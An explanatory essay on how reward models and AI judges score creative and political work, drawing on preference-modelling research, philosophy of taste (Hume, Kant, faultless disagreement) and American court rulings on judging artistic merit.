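# Should reward models and AI evaluators judge the worth of contested art, writing and politics?

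## How reward models and AI evaluators score an answer

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that reads a request and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. AI developers train chatbots and image generators to score highly on reward models. They also use automated scores to choose training data and compare finished systems, and researchers have tried them on students' exam answers. A *grader* is any automated system that scores or ranks outputs. Graders are most useful for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, and informed people tend to disagree about what a good answer is on those same tasks.

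*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a poem about a girl who doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and the speaker's feelings won't. The model in training wrote eight poems. The one that begins "She doesn't give me butterflies, / Not the flutter, not the flight" got the lowest reward, 1.07. The one that begins "She doesn't give me butterflies— / no flutter, no frantic flight" got the highest, 1.95. Training on these rewards makes the model more likely to write poems like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write poems like the lowest-scoring one.

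Language models, not people, set these numbers. One model wrote four criteria for the request and weighted them: 3 points each for being an original poem and for expressing the contrast the user wanted, and 2 points each for poetic craft and for a sincere romantic tone. Another model compared the eight poems two at a time, all 28 pairs, on each criterion. The "Not the flutter" poem lost all seven of its comparisons on the requested contrast. On craft, it took 29 percent of the available points, against 93 percent for the "frantic flight" poem. The paper prints only the poems' opening lines, and it is hard to see so wide a gap in those. Win rates for being an original poem ranged from 29 to 89 percent, even though the judge could call a tie and one might expect eight poems to tie on that criterion.

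### From human choices to a score

The older way to build a grader is to train it on human judgments. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company used this method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired annotators compared outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output the annotators would prefer, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

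The rating scale affects what annotators can express. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, so that annotators have to lean one way. The early project that used the eight-point scale then discarded the strength of each preference and kept only the winner. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

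Some pairs of answers can be ranked without a human annotator. Lambert prints two poems about a goldfish, one written under an instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and one written without it. If the prompt includes that instruction, a simple check can label the g poem as the better answer. Lambert also says the other poem is of lower quality, but that is a reader's opinion that no check supports.

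To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a partly trained reward model gives poem A a score of 1.2 and poem B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A about 73% of the time. If an annotator picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty over the dataset, which widens some gaps and narrows or reverses others.

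The scale has no fixed zero, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73 percent, and a score of 1.2 has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same request. The gap between two scores tracks the share of annotators who prefer one poem, not how much better it is. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether their preference is strong or slight. If they split 50 to 50, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as for two poems that nobody can tell apart. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that most datasets have too few votes on each pair to show such splits reliably. A reward model therefore has to infer them from scattered choices about other pairs.

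OpenAI chose the annotators who cast those votes partly through a screening test and gave them written instructions. It warned that their preferences might not match those of any broader group. It also thought that following the average annotator's preferences could be the wrong goal, for example when a text disproportionately affects a minority. It left to later work the question of how its models behave on inputs where people disagree about the right answer.

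Reward models trained on the same votes can still score answers differently, because developers normally build them from existing language models and some of those models' leanings carry over. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, recall two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom".

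### From a score to a trained model

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the request and y is an answer. π is the model in training, represented by the probabilities it assigns to every possible answer, and π_ref is the reference model, the same model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average, over the answers π now writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under π than under π_ref. An answer that has become ten times more likely contributes ln 10, about 2.3. The penalty weight β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

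Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen, and without some restraint the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also give the exact solution, which researchers had derived before them:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all answers makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gave an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write poems A and B, and the score gap is 1 as before. With β at 1, the trained model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the 73-to-27 split that the reward model predicts among annotators. With β at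 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so a small β can make the answers much less varied.

Real training runs move towards this limit without reaching it. Shen and colleagues set their penalty weight to 0.001 and stopped after 480 steps, far too early to reach ratios of that size. Papers also use β differently. Christian and colleagues multiply the reward by β, while Rafailov and colleagues divide it by β, so a large β in one paper corresponds to a small β in the other.

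Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization, which trains a language model without a separate reward model. The method expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, then trains the model directly on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Those choices push the model towards the same target as a separate reward model would.

### Four kinds of grader

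The reward model that OpenAI trained on its annotators' choices is a scalar reward model. In such a model, a small extra layer on top of a language model gives the whole answer a single number, without reasons. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites evidence that scalar reward models are brittle predictors of how good a language model trained with them will be.

Generative reward models write text first, and the developer extracts the score from it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a variant that produces a critique alongside a final number. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with generative grading for tasks that are hard to check simply. The model in training now also acts as the grader, and it learns to judge and write together. DeepSeek sees an advantage in needing only a small set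 of human annotations, since the model's own reasoning covers the rest. For arguments about taste, this is also a drawback, because fewer people have influenced the verdict.

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, often without special training. Its verdicts depend heavily on the prompt. The one in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) casts the model as a "highly stern and professional expert" and requires it to choose one of two responses. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the system records a tie only when the two verdicts conflict. Because the judge cannot call two responses equally good, a tie is a sign of inconsistency. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) forces comparison differently, with prompts that require the model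 to score each poem in a set from 1 to 5 and rank the whole set.

Many AI judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which lead to one overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that gives the judge each criterion in a separate call. In the simplest case, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so a poem that met every criterion in the butterfly rubric except craft would score 8 out of 10. A rubric improves on a bare number by making the standard visible, but it doesn't justify the weights, such as the two points out of ten that a language model assigned to craft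 in the butterfly rubric.

Aesthetic predictors give each picture a single score, as scalar reward models do for text. Developers usually take a network that already turns images into lists of numbers and train a small layer on top to predict the rating people would give. The input can be the image alone, without a request, so the score is a general estimate of how attractive the picture is, whatever its maker was trying to do.

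Researchers can test reward models and AI judges on the same pairs of texts, since both favour one text in each pair. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested seven reward models and fourteen AI judges on pairs of creative texts. It counted a reward model as right if the model gave the higher score to the text that people had preferred, and an AI judge as right if the judge picked that text.

### What the scores are for

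Using scores in training has the most far-reaching effect, because the model learns to produce the kind of answer the grader prefers. Filtering is a less conspicuous use. A developer can generate many answers to each prompt, discard all but the highest-scoring ones and train the next model on those, a procedure that Lambert calls rejection sampling.

AI judges also score finished systems on benchmarks, and a judge can end up scoring a system it helped train. Shen and colleagues report that their method averages 63.02 across four benchmarks, one of them for writing, against 61.79 for the best rival. The same AI judge supplied the rewards in training and scored those benchmarks. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a better fit to that judge's preferences, and it might not appear under other judges. The choice of judge can matter for research reports too. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared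 AI research assistants from Google and OpenAI, Google's scored higher under both of their judges, but the lead was statistically significant under only one.

Finally, AI graders also mark people's work. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on students' written answers to college chemistry questions, which human graders had already marked criterion by criterion. With five worked examples in the prompt, the AI judge agreed with the humans on 80.7 percent of decisions. On about one decision in five, a student would have got a different mark, though in chemistry the student can at least appeal to the facts.

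Some graders can decline to pick a winner or give a score. The butterfly judge could declare a tie on any criterion. Autorubric includes a "cannot assess" verdict for submissions that don't contain enough information, and the developer can have the software leave those criteria out of the score. If a comparison still fails after three attempts, Shen and colleagues' system gives every answer in the group the same neutral reward. Because training responds only to differences within the group, the model learns nothing from that comparison. In these systems, abstention mostly handles missing information and technical faults. But two readers can understand both poems and still prefer different ones, and the same is true of two essays on abortion or immigration. A score has to put one work above the other, which leaves open what a grader should do when the difference between them is one of taste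 or political conviction.

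## What makes the worth of a work contested

A reader may like one poem less than another because it gets a date wrong, ignores the request, has a faulty metre, doesn't move them or takes a side they oppose. A single score combines these reasons, so it helps to separate five things a grader may have to judge. *Factual correctness* is whether a work's claims about the world are true. *Fidelity* is whether the work does what the request asked for. *Craft* is skill that people can agree on even when they disagree about the work's worth, such as keeping a metre or arguing logically. *Worth* is how good or valuable the work is overall, beyond its correctness and craft. *Position* is the view the work takes on a disputed question.

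Suppose that a town library opened in 1910, the council plans to close it, and someone asks for four rhyming lines against the plan:

> The council wants to lock the door  
> That opened first in nineteen-four.  
> A town that sells its books for gold  
> Grows rich, and dull, and quickly old.

The poem does what the user asked, and its metre and rhymes hold, as even a reader who finds it smug can agree. The date is wrong, but correcting it would damage the craft, because "nineteen-ten" doesn't rhyme with "door". Changing the last two lines to "A town that heats deserted shelves / Leaves us to pay, and freeze, ourselves" would reverse the poem's position and keep the metre and rhyme, but the poem would no longer fit the request. Readers may still disagree about the poem's worth. One may remember the original last line for years while another thinks it sounds like a slogan, and the other four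 judgements don't settle which of them is right.

How much each judgement matters depends on the kind of work. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that every work has a purpose and is better or worse depending on how well it serves that purpose. He says history should instruct, eloquence should persuade and poetry should please, and that many of poetry's beauties rest on falsehood and exaggeration. A wrong date therefore does more harm in a history of the library than in a poem about it.

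Craft is also harder to separate from worth than the definitions suggest. Hume observes that everyone who speaks a language praises elegance and blames affectation, but critics stop agreeing when they turn to particular works, because they mean different things by the words. The butterfly rubric is open to this problem because two judges can both want "a sincere romantic tone" and hear it in different poems.

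### Hume's qualified critics

Hume takes seriously the view that taste cannot be mistaken. On this view, an opinion can be false because it refers to something outside the mind, but pleasure in a poem refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers with a thousand different reactions would all be right. Hume replies that nobody believes this when two works differ greatly in quality. Ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton would, he says, be like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison, but few critics now would put Addison above Bunyan.

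Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show that some people's taste is better than others'. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. For Hume, fine taste detects small things that are really there. But the key doesn't show how much a hint of leather should lower anyone's opinion of the wine, and arguments about a work's worth are often about how much such details should matter.

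Hume holds that good critics combine this delicacy with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and that their "joint verdict" is the true standard of taste. Philosophers have often objected that this is circular, because we need to know which works are good before we can pick out the good critics. Hume answers that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He also points to Homer, whom readers still admired after two thousand years of changing governments and religions. But freedom from prejudice looks especially hard to certify, since Hume himself takes it for granted in the same essay that "a peasant or Indian" would greatly admire the coarsest painting.

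Even good critics will differ in ways that Hume calls blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide which preference is right. So Hume's account implies that a correct ranking exists for some pairs of works and not for others. Where one exists, annotators' votes are evidence of it only to the extent that the annotators resemble the good critics Hume describes.

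### Kant on agreement without proof

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), separates what is agreeable from what is beautiful. Someone who calls Canary wine agreeable will happily accept the correction "agreeable to me". Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to call a poem "beautiful for me", because anyone who calls a poem beautiful is demanding that other people agree, even if the speaker knows that they won't.

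Kant argues that nobody can prove a poem is beautiful. If a hundred people praise a poem that I do not find beautiful, I may begin to doubt my own taste, but their praise does not prove me wrong. Critics' rules cannot prove it either. Even if I like every ingredient a cook lists, I will still judge the dish by tasting it. Kant gives the example of a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful even though the public and his friends disagree. He changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement.

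If judgements of taste rested on concepts, people could settle them by proof, but if they rested on no concept, arguing about them would be pointless. Kant answers that they rest on a concept too indeterminate to prove anything with. This concept is the idea of something beyond the reach of the senses that underlies both the object and the person judging it. One can reject this metaphysics and still think that he described arguments about art accurately, since people argue as if there were a right answer but fail to prove it.

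On this view, a grader can meaningfully claim that a score is correct, but neither a vote count nor a rubric can establish that it is. Votes do show what tends to please people. Kant says that a host who can entertain so that every guest enjoys the evening has a kind of taste, but that the host's rules are only generalisations from experience. A reward model trained on annotators' choices is, at best, in the same position.

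### Disagreement in which nobody errs

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel asks whether two people can contradict each other without either making a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes Picasso is better. Both know the paintings and have thought about them, so perhaps each has the view she ought to have.

There seems to be a short argument that either Olivia or Felicity has made a mistake. Either Matisse is better or he isn't. If he is, Felicity's belief is false, if he isn't, Olivia's is, and believing something false is a mistake.

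A realist accepts that one of the two people is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. A milder realist adds that neither of them reasoned badly. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how a flawless method could lead a fully informed person to a false belief. If the evidence didn't settle the matter, she should not have formed a view.

Another solution is to say that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, in which case she and Felicity don't disagree. Kölbel objects that people distinguish believing that Matisse is better from believing that they prefer him. Someone who thought Matisse was better on Monday and changes their mind on Wednesday will say that their earlier belief was false, while granting that they did prefer him on Monday.

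Kölbel's own solution makes truth relative to a perspective, so that a mistake is a belief that is untrue from the believer's own perspective. The correct answer for Olivia then differs from the correct answer for Felicity, and no single score can be right for both. People can still be mistaken. For example, someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be wrong, from their own perspective, about whether she was prettier than another.

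Some philosophers deny that careful, lasting disagreement requires relative truth. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a milder realism, on which two people who share all their information and standards can disagree without reasoning badly, even though only one is right. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, likewise argues that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with realism. So a poem may have a correct score even if careful readers stay divided over it. But a majority of annotators doesn't make a score correct on any of these accounts.

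### Why annotators disagree

Suppose that three of ten annotators prefer poem B to poem A. They may have misread the instructions, they may be the only three who know enough poetry to notice that A copies a famous poem, or they may like plain writing better than ornament. The ten votes put A's score above B's by the same amount in every case. But votes based on a misreading should not count, votes from the annotators who noticed the copying should probably outweigh the other seven, and nobody has grounds to correct a preference for plain writing.

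*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that majority voting can leave true experts outnumbered and hide minority views. Hume's two wine tasters, for example, would have been outvoted. Plain inconsistency also matters, and the survey cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagreed about chatbot answers and attributed most of the disagreement to individual preferences rather than error. One request was for a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". One answer had a "mumbling pot" and the other a "kitchen-bramble", and choosing between them was a matter of taste. In other cases the request was vague, and each answer fit a reasonable reading of it. Those disagreements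 were about fidelity to the request, and clearer wording might remove them. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual vote.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to write the difference down. For tasks with more than one defensible answer, they give each annotator a personal truth:

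μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the reading of item j that the annotators share, and δ_ij is annotator i's own stable departure from it. The annotator's label also depends on the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits and expertise, and temporary conditions such as tiredness. A single score per poem cannot represent δ_ij, so a developer who averages the votes treats a real difference of values as an accidental error.

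Content is *contested* when informed people disagree about its worth or position for reasons other than error or carelessness. Differences in knowledge can be hard to separate from differences in values. Xu and Jurgens mention research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The community members presumably knew more about what the words meant, but they may also have cared about different things.

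### Does the disagreement shrink?

One way to test why annotators disagree is to give them training, time and information and see whether they still disagree. Careless mistakes should disappear on a second look and gaps in expertise should narrow with teaching, but differences in values should remain.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that allows part of this test, though the task is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, not judging poems. Four annotators labelled each of 500 items and explained each label. Two months later, they judged whether the labels and explanations made sense. A label given for a bad reason counted as an error, while different labels given for good reasons counted as real variation.

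When Chew and colleagues took the consensus label as the truth, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others. Part of this difference comes from their method, because they identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. When they instead took each annotator's own later judgement as the truth, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators were, if anything, more likely to stand by their labels on ambiguous items, so a majority vote would have counted many considered judgements as mistakes.

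The test can mislead in both directions. Disagreement can persist even when one side is wrong. A person who lacks medical knowledge may give the same wrong answer two months later, and a prejudiced reader may resist every correction. If Davis is right, even two fully informed people with the same standards can keep disagreeing about a question that has one correct answer.

Disagreement can also shrink when nobody was wrong. Annotators who train together may learn what their employer wants and stop reporting what they think. Kant's young poet may adapt to the public's taste to win recognition, while privately believing that taste is false. A reader of twenty who prefers Ovid and a reader of forty who prefers Horace may well agree in twenty years just because the younger one has aged, but on Hume's account that reader won't have corrected an error. Homer's reputation has lasted two thousand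 years, and nobody training a reward model can wait that long to see whether a work's reputation lasts.

### Six cases

Six cases show how the five judgements combine. A user asks an image generator for a deliberately ugly collage in the style of Dada, the movement that mocked conventional art during and after the First World War. Two stories answer the same request, one full of clichés and the other original. One essay argues for abortion rights and another against them, and the two match in length, evidence and quality of argument. A persuasive essay urges parents to refuse the measles vaccine, falsely claiming that it causes autism. A skilful, memorable poem presents one race as inferior. An AI judge marks a pupil's essay on whether Macbeth is to blame for his own downfall.

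| Case | Correctness | Fidelity | Craft | Worth | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dadaist collage | Not at issue | High, since the user wanted ugliness | Skilled, but not in making things pretty | Contested | Mockery of good taste |
| Cliché-ridden and original stories | Not at issue in fiction | Equal | Both competent, though clichés may count as a fault | Contested | Not at issue |
| Essays on abortion rights | Equal | Equal | Equal | Hard to judge apart from position | Opposed and contested |
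| Essay with false medical claim | Fails on the central claim | High | Clear prose, sound reasoning from a false premise | Depends on how much truth matters to it | Against vaccination, because of the false claim |
| Racist verse | Any factual claims are false | High, if the user asked for it | High | Disputed: does the message spoil the poem? | Racist |
| School essay | Plot and quotations are checkable | Does it answer the question? | Structure and argument | Insight, on which teachers may differ | Either answer is defensible |

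Some of these entries are open to argument. The clichés are a fault of craft if everyone who notices them minds them, but a reader who wants a familiar, comforting story may notice them and not mind. The vaccine essay may divide readers as sharply as the abortion essays do, but its central claim isn't contested in the sense defined above, because the disagreement comes from error.

The dispute over the racist verse is about whether a poem's worth can be judged separately from its position at all. Hume thought that critics should forgive old poems their odd customs and most of their mistaken theories, but not the description of vicious conduct without condemnation, which he called "a real deformity". Someone else may be just as opposed to racism as Hume's critic and still call the verse a good poem with a vile message.

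A school essay is scored for a different purpose than the other cases. The pupil gets the mark and may learn from it what counts as good writing. A teacher may also give credit for a risky reading that isn't fully convincing, because the exercise is meant to teach the pupil to think about the play.

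## Why courts decline to judge art, and where they judge it anyway

A teacher marking an essay on *Macbeth* has to decide how good it is. American judges in copyright cases say that they must not do the same for a picture or a song. They follow a principle of *aesthetic non-discrimination*, under which copyright protection does not depend on a judge's view of a work's artistic merit. The principle comes from a 1903 dispute about circus posters, *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.*

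### The circus posters

The Great Wallace Show, a circus, ran out of the posters the Courier Lithographing Company had made for it and ordered more from a competitor, the Donaldson Lithographing Company. Donaldson copied three of Courier's designs, and Courier sued, with one of its partners, George Bleistein, as a named plaintiff. One design showed a ballet, one a family performing on bicycles, and one a group of people whitened to look like statues.

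Donaldson argued, among other things, that copyright did not cover mere advertising, and the trial judge agreed. He could not believe that Congress had meant to protect "such tawdry pictures" with a penalty of a dollar for every copy (Bracha, 2008, *Commentary on Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co. (1903)*). The appeals court relied on the Constitution, which lets Congress grant copyrights to promote "the progress of science and useful arts". The judges thought that a picture with no value except as an advertisement promoted neither.

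There were precedents both for and against these rulings. In 1867, a court refused copyright to a stage spectacle because calling it a dramatic composition would be "an insult to the genius of the English drama". But in 1845, Justice Joseph Story had said it made no difference whether the plaintiff's work was better or worse, since the public would not use it if it was worse.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts, with two of its nine justices dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the majority opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full. Much of it is ordinary interpretation of the statute, which covered "pictorial illustrations", and the posters were pictures. Holmes reasoned that if pictures could advertise soap, they could advertise a circus, and that a rule against pictures of ballet would exclude the paintings of Degas.

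Holmes was willing to recognise craft in the posters. He quoted the critic John Ruskin's remark that a beginner who tries to copy even the cheapest newspaper woodcut will fail, and he found the posters original in their figures, lines and colours. Bracha points out that Holmes could have stopped there, because recent precedents already protected work that showed skill and creativity. Instead, he went on to argue that judges should not assess artistic worth at all.

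Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent mostly quoted the appeals court and added that the Constitution's copyright clause did not cover "a mere advertisement of a circus". Holmes later wrote that he had been "upholding the cause of low art" while Harlan, "not exactly an esthete, dissented for high art". The joke is a little unfair to Harlan, because if copyright exists to promote progress, it is reasonable to ask whether a particular work does so.

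### Why Holmes thought judging worth was dangerous

Holmes gave three reasons, and they don't all support the same rule. One was that it would be "a dangerous undertaking for persons trained only to the law" to make themselves the final judges of a picture's worth. Taken alone, this concern about competence only supports finding a better judge, such as a panel of curators.

He also worried that some works of genius would be so new that they would repel people until the public had "learned the new language" in which the artist spoke. He doubted that Goya's etchings or Manet's paintings would have been sure of protection when people first saw them. A panel of curators doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse, because curators have spent their careers learning to understand earlier art.

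Finally, Holmes defended popular work against judges who might deny copyright to pictures that appealed to people less educated than themselves. If the pictures interested any public, he argued, they had commercial value, and it would be bold to say that they had no aesthetic or educational value. "The taste of any public", he wrote, "is not to be treated with contempt." His argument applies even to judges with excellent taste, so he differs from Hume, who would have let his qualified critics overrule the crowd at the circus.

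Holmes still needed some sign that the posters were worth protecting, and he found it in Donaldson's wish to copy them. Bracha reads this as putting the market in place of the judge. The market test suits the posters better than it suits Manet, since a painting that repels everyone has no market. In copyright this does little harm, because few people will copy such a painting, and the artist loses little by having no right to stop them.

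Copyright also makes it unusually easy to decline to judge. A court can protect the posters and the Manet without deciding which is better, because protecting one takes nothing from the other. When Congress rewrote copyright law in 1976, the House report said the definition of pictorial works implied no standard of taste, aesthetic value or quality.

### Merit and meaning

Judges who decline to rank works may still have to interpret them. *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) concerned a bawdy version of Roy Orbison's "Pretty Woman" that the rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded without a licence. The group claimed *fair use*, a defence that allows some unlicensed borrowing for purposes such as criticism or comment. The Supreme Court cited *Bleistein* and said it did not matter whether a parody was in good or bad taste. But the Court still had to decide whether the song was a parody, so it compared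 the lyrics and concluded that listeners could take the new version as a comment on the naivety of the old one.

The Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023) tested how far judges may go in interpreting art. Andy Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, though he had permission for only one. As *Say It with Pictures* (2024) recounts, another portrait in the series, *Orange Prince*, appeared on a magazine edition commemorating Prince. Goldsmith objected, and the foundation that controls Warhol's work asked a court to declare the portrait fair use. The trial court agreed, finding that Warhol had transformed the photograph.

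The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed that ruling. It said judges should not "assume the role of art critic" and look for the intent or meaning behind works, and it quoted Holmes's warning about a "dangerous undertaking." Fagundes (2023) argues in *Who Is the Bad Art Judge* that the court stretched a rule against ranking art to forbid interpreting it as well. Holmes warned judges about deciding the "worth" of pictures, but his opinion did not stop them from working out what a picture meant.

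Fagundes adds that judges could not decide copyright cases without analysing the works. When a Christian rapper claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" copied his song, the appeals court had to compare the music. It found that the two songs shared a short repeated figure composers had used for centuries, so the rapper did not own it. The judges could reach that conclusion without liking or disliking either song.

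The Supreme Court also ruled for Goldsmith, but called the Second Circuit's use of *Bleistein* "correct in part". It said judges should not evaluate a work's artistic significance, but should consider its meaning, as far as it can reasonably be perceived, when the case requires it. Goldsmith won because her photograph and the foundation's licensed use of the portrait had substantially the same purpose, and the use was commercial. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence, quoted in Jenner & Block's *Putting the Use Back in Fair Use*, that nothing in the law required judges "to try their hand at art criticism".

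Separating merit from meaning is useful, but it doesn't make a court neutral about art. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* observes that the majority's analysis resembled formalist philosophy of art. Formalists think people should interpret a work by what they can see or hear in it, while their opponents think the artist's purpose and the work's setting matter too.

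Soucek (2017), in *Aesthetic Judgment in Law*, shows why a court may have to choose between these views. Suppose a photographer cares only about visual composition, and another artist makes an indistinguishable copy as part of a different project, as Sherrie Levine did with photographs by Walker Evans. A formalist sees the same picture twice, while someone who considers the second artist's project sees a new work with a new meaning. A judge can refuse to say which picture is better, but can't decide whether the second has a new meaning without first deciding whether to consider the artist's project.

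### Where judges rule on art anyway

Soucek argues more broadly that American law constantly judges art, despite what judges say about Holmes. He distinguishes "retail" judgements about particular objects, such as whether a piece of bronze is a sculpture, from "wholesale" judgements about what counts as art or artistic value. Judges often make wholesale judgements without noticing.

In 1926, customs officials in New York refused to treat Constantin Brancusi's *Bird in Space* as art. Original sculptures entered duty-free, but the officials thought this abstract bronze, which looked nothing like a bird, was a manufactured metal object subject to a 40 percent duty. An earlier court had defined sculpture as the imitation of natural objects. An expert the appraiser consulted thought that Brancusi "left too much to the imagination", and so helped bring about what Holmes had worried would happen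 to new work.

When Brancusi appealed, six artists, critics and curators testified for him and two testified for the government. In 1928, the customs court accepted that a new school of art portrayed abstract ideas, and said it had to take account of this school whether or not the judges sympathised with it. The judges relied on the witnesses for their knowledge of modern art, but they also relied on their own finding that the object was "pleasing to look at and highly ornamental". Soucek notes that they had confused whether something is art with whether it is beautiful. By that reasoning, the court might have charged duty on a deliberately ugly Dadaist bronze.

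In obscenity cases, a judgement about art can decide whether someone goes to prison. The constitutional right to free speech does not cover obscenity, which *Miller v. California* (1973) defined with a three-part test. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. It must also, taken as a whole, lack "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value". A work that has such value is therefore not legally obscene, however offensive people find it.

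In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a work's artistic value, unlike its prurience or offensiveness, does not depend on local standards. The test is whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that this was the most faithful reading of *Miller*, but he thought artistic value was impossible to assess objectively. He wrote that reasoning has little to do with aesthetics, so the reasonable man is of little help, and that there is "no use litigating" about taste.

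Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, wanted to protect a work if *some* reasonable people could find serious value in it. Suppose a few film scholars admire an explicit film and most sensible viewers see nothing in it. The majority's test would allow a jury to decide that the reasonable person sides with the viewers, and convict. The scholars' view would be enough to save the film under Stevens's test. His test suits contested work better, because jurors can apply it without deciding which group is right.

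The reasonable person is imaginary, so real jurors and judges have to supply that person's opinion. In a 1980 case about *Penthouse* and two other magazines, one appeals judge counted the offensive pages, and the court noted worthwhile material such as *Playboy*'s interview with Jean-Paul Sartre. The judges then ruled on whether each magazine had serious value, with little explanation of how they had weighed the offensive pages against the worthwhile material. In 2013, a literature professor testified that a defendant's sexually explicit stories used complex literary techniques, but said that he would not teach them. The court found that the stories lacked "even slight artistic value".

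Judges assess artistic merit less directly under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which lets artists prevent the destruction of a work "of recognized stature". In a leading 1994 case, a trial court held that art experts, other members of the artistic community or some cross-section of society must acknowledge the work's merit. Judges can therefore rely on witnesses to establish who admires the work, instead of deciding for themselves how good it is.

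The best-known test of this rule concerned 5Pointz, a group of industrial buildings in Queens, New York, where graffiti artists had painted for years with the owner's permission. The owner whitewashed the walls in 2013. In 2018, a federal judge who had heard the case with an advisory jury awarded the artists $6.75 million for 45 works, and the Second Circuit upheld the award in *Castillo v. G&M Realty* (2020). The appeals court said that artistic quality is generally the most important part of a work's stature, and that the recognition that counts typically comes from the artistic community. The court therefore looked to curators, critics and other artists to vouch for a work's quality.

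The rule worked well for the graffiti artists, but it protects art only after somebody important has noticed it, so Manet's early paintings might not have qualified. *The 5 Pointz case* (2018), a blog post, argues that such cultural gatekeeping underlay almost every part of copyright long before this statute. It suggests limiting the problem by repeating that copyright law is not concerned with quality, which is hard to do when a statute makes protection depend on stature. Judges who hear from experts may still have to interpret the art themselves. In one dispute, experts disagreed about whether peeling paint was damage or part of a work's comment on natural decay, and the judge had to decide whose theory of the work was more credible.

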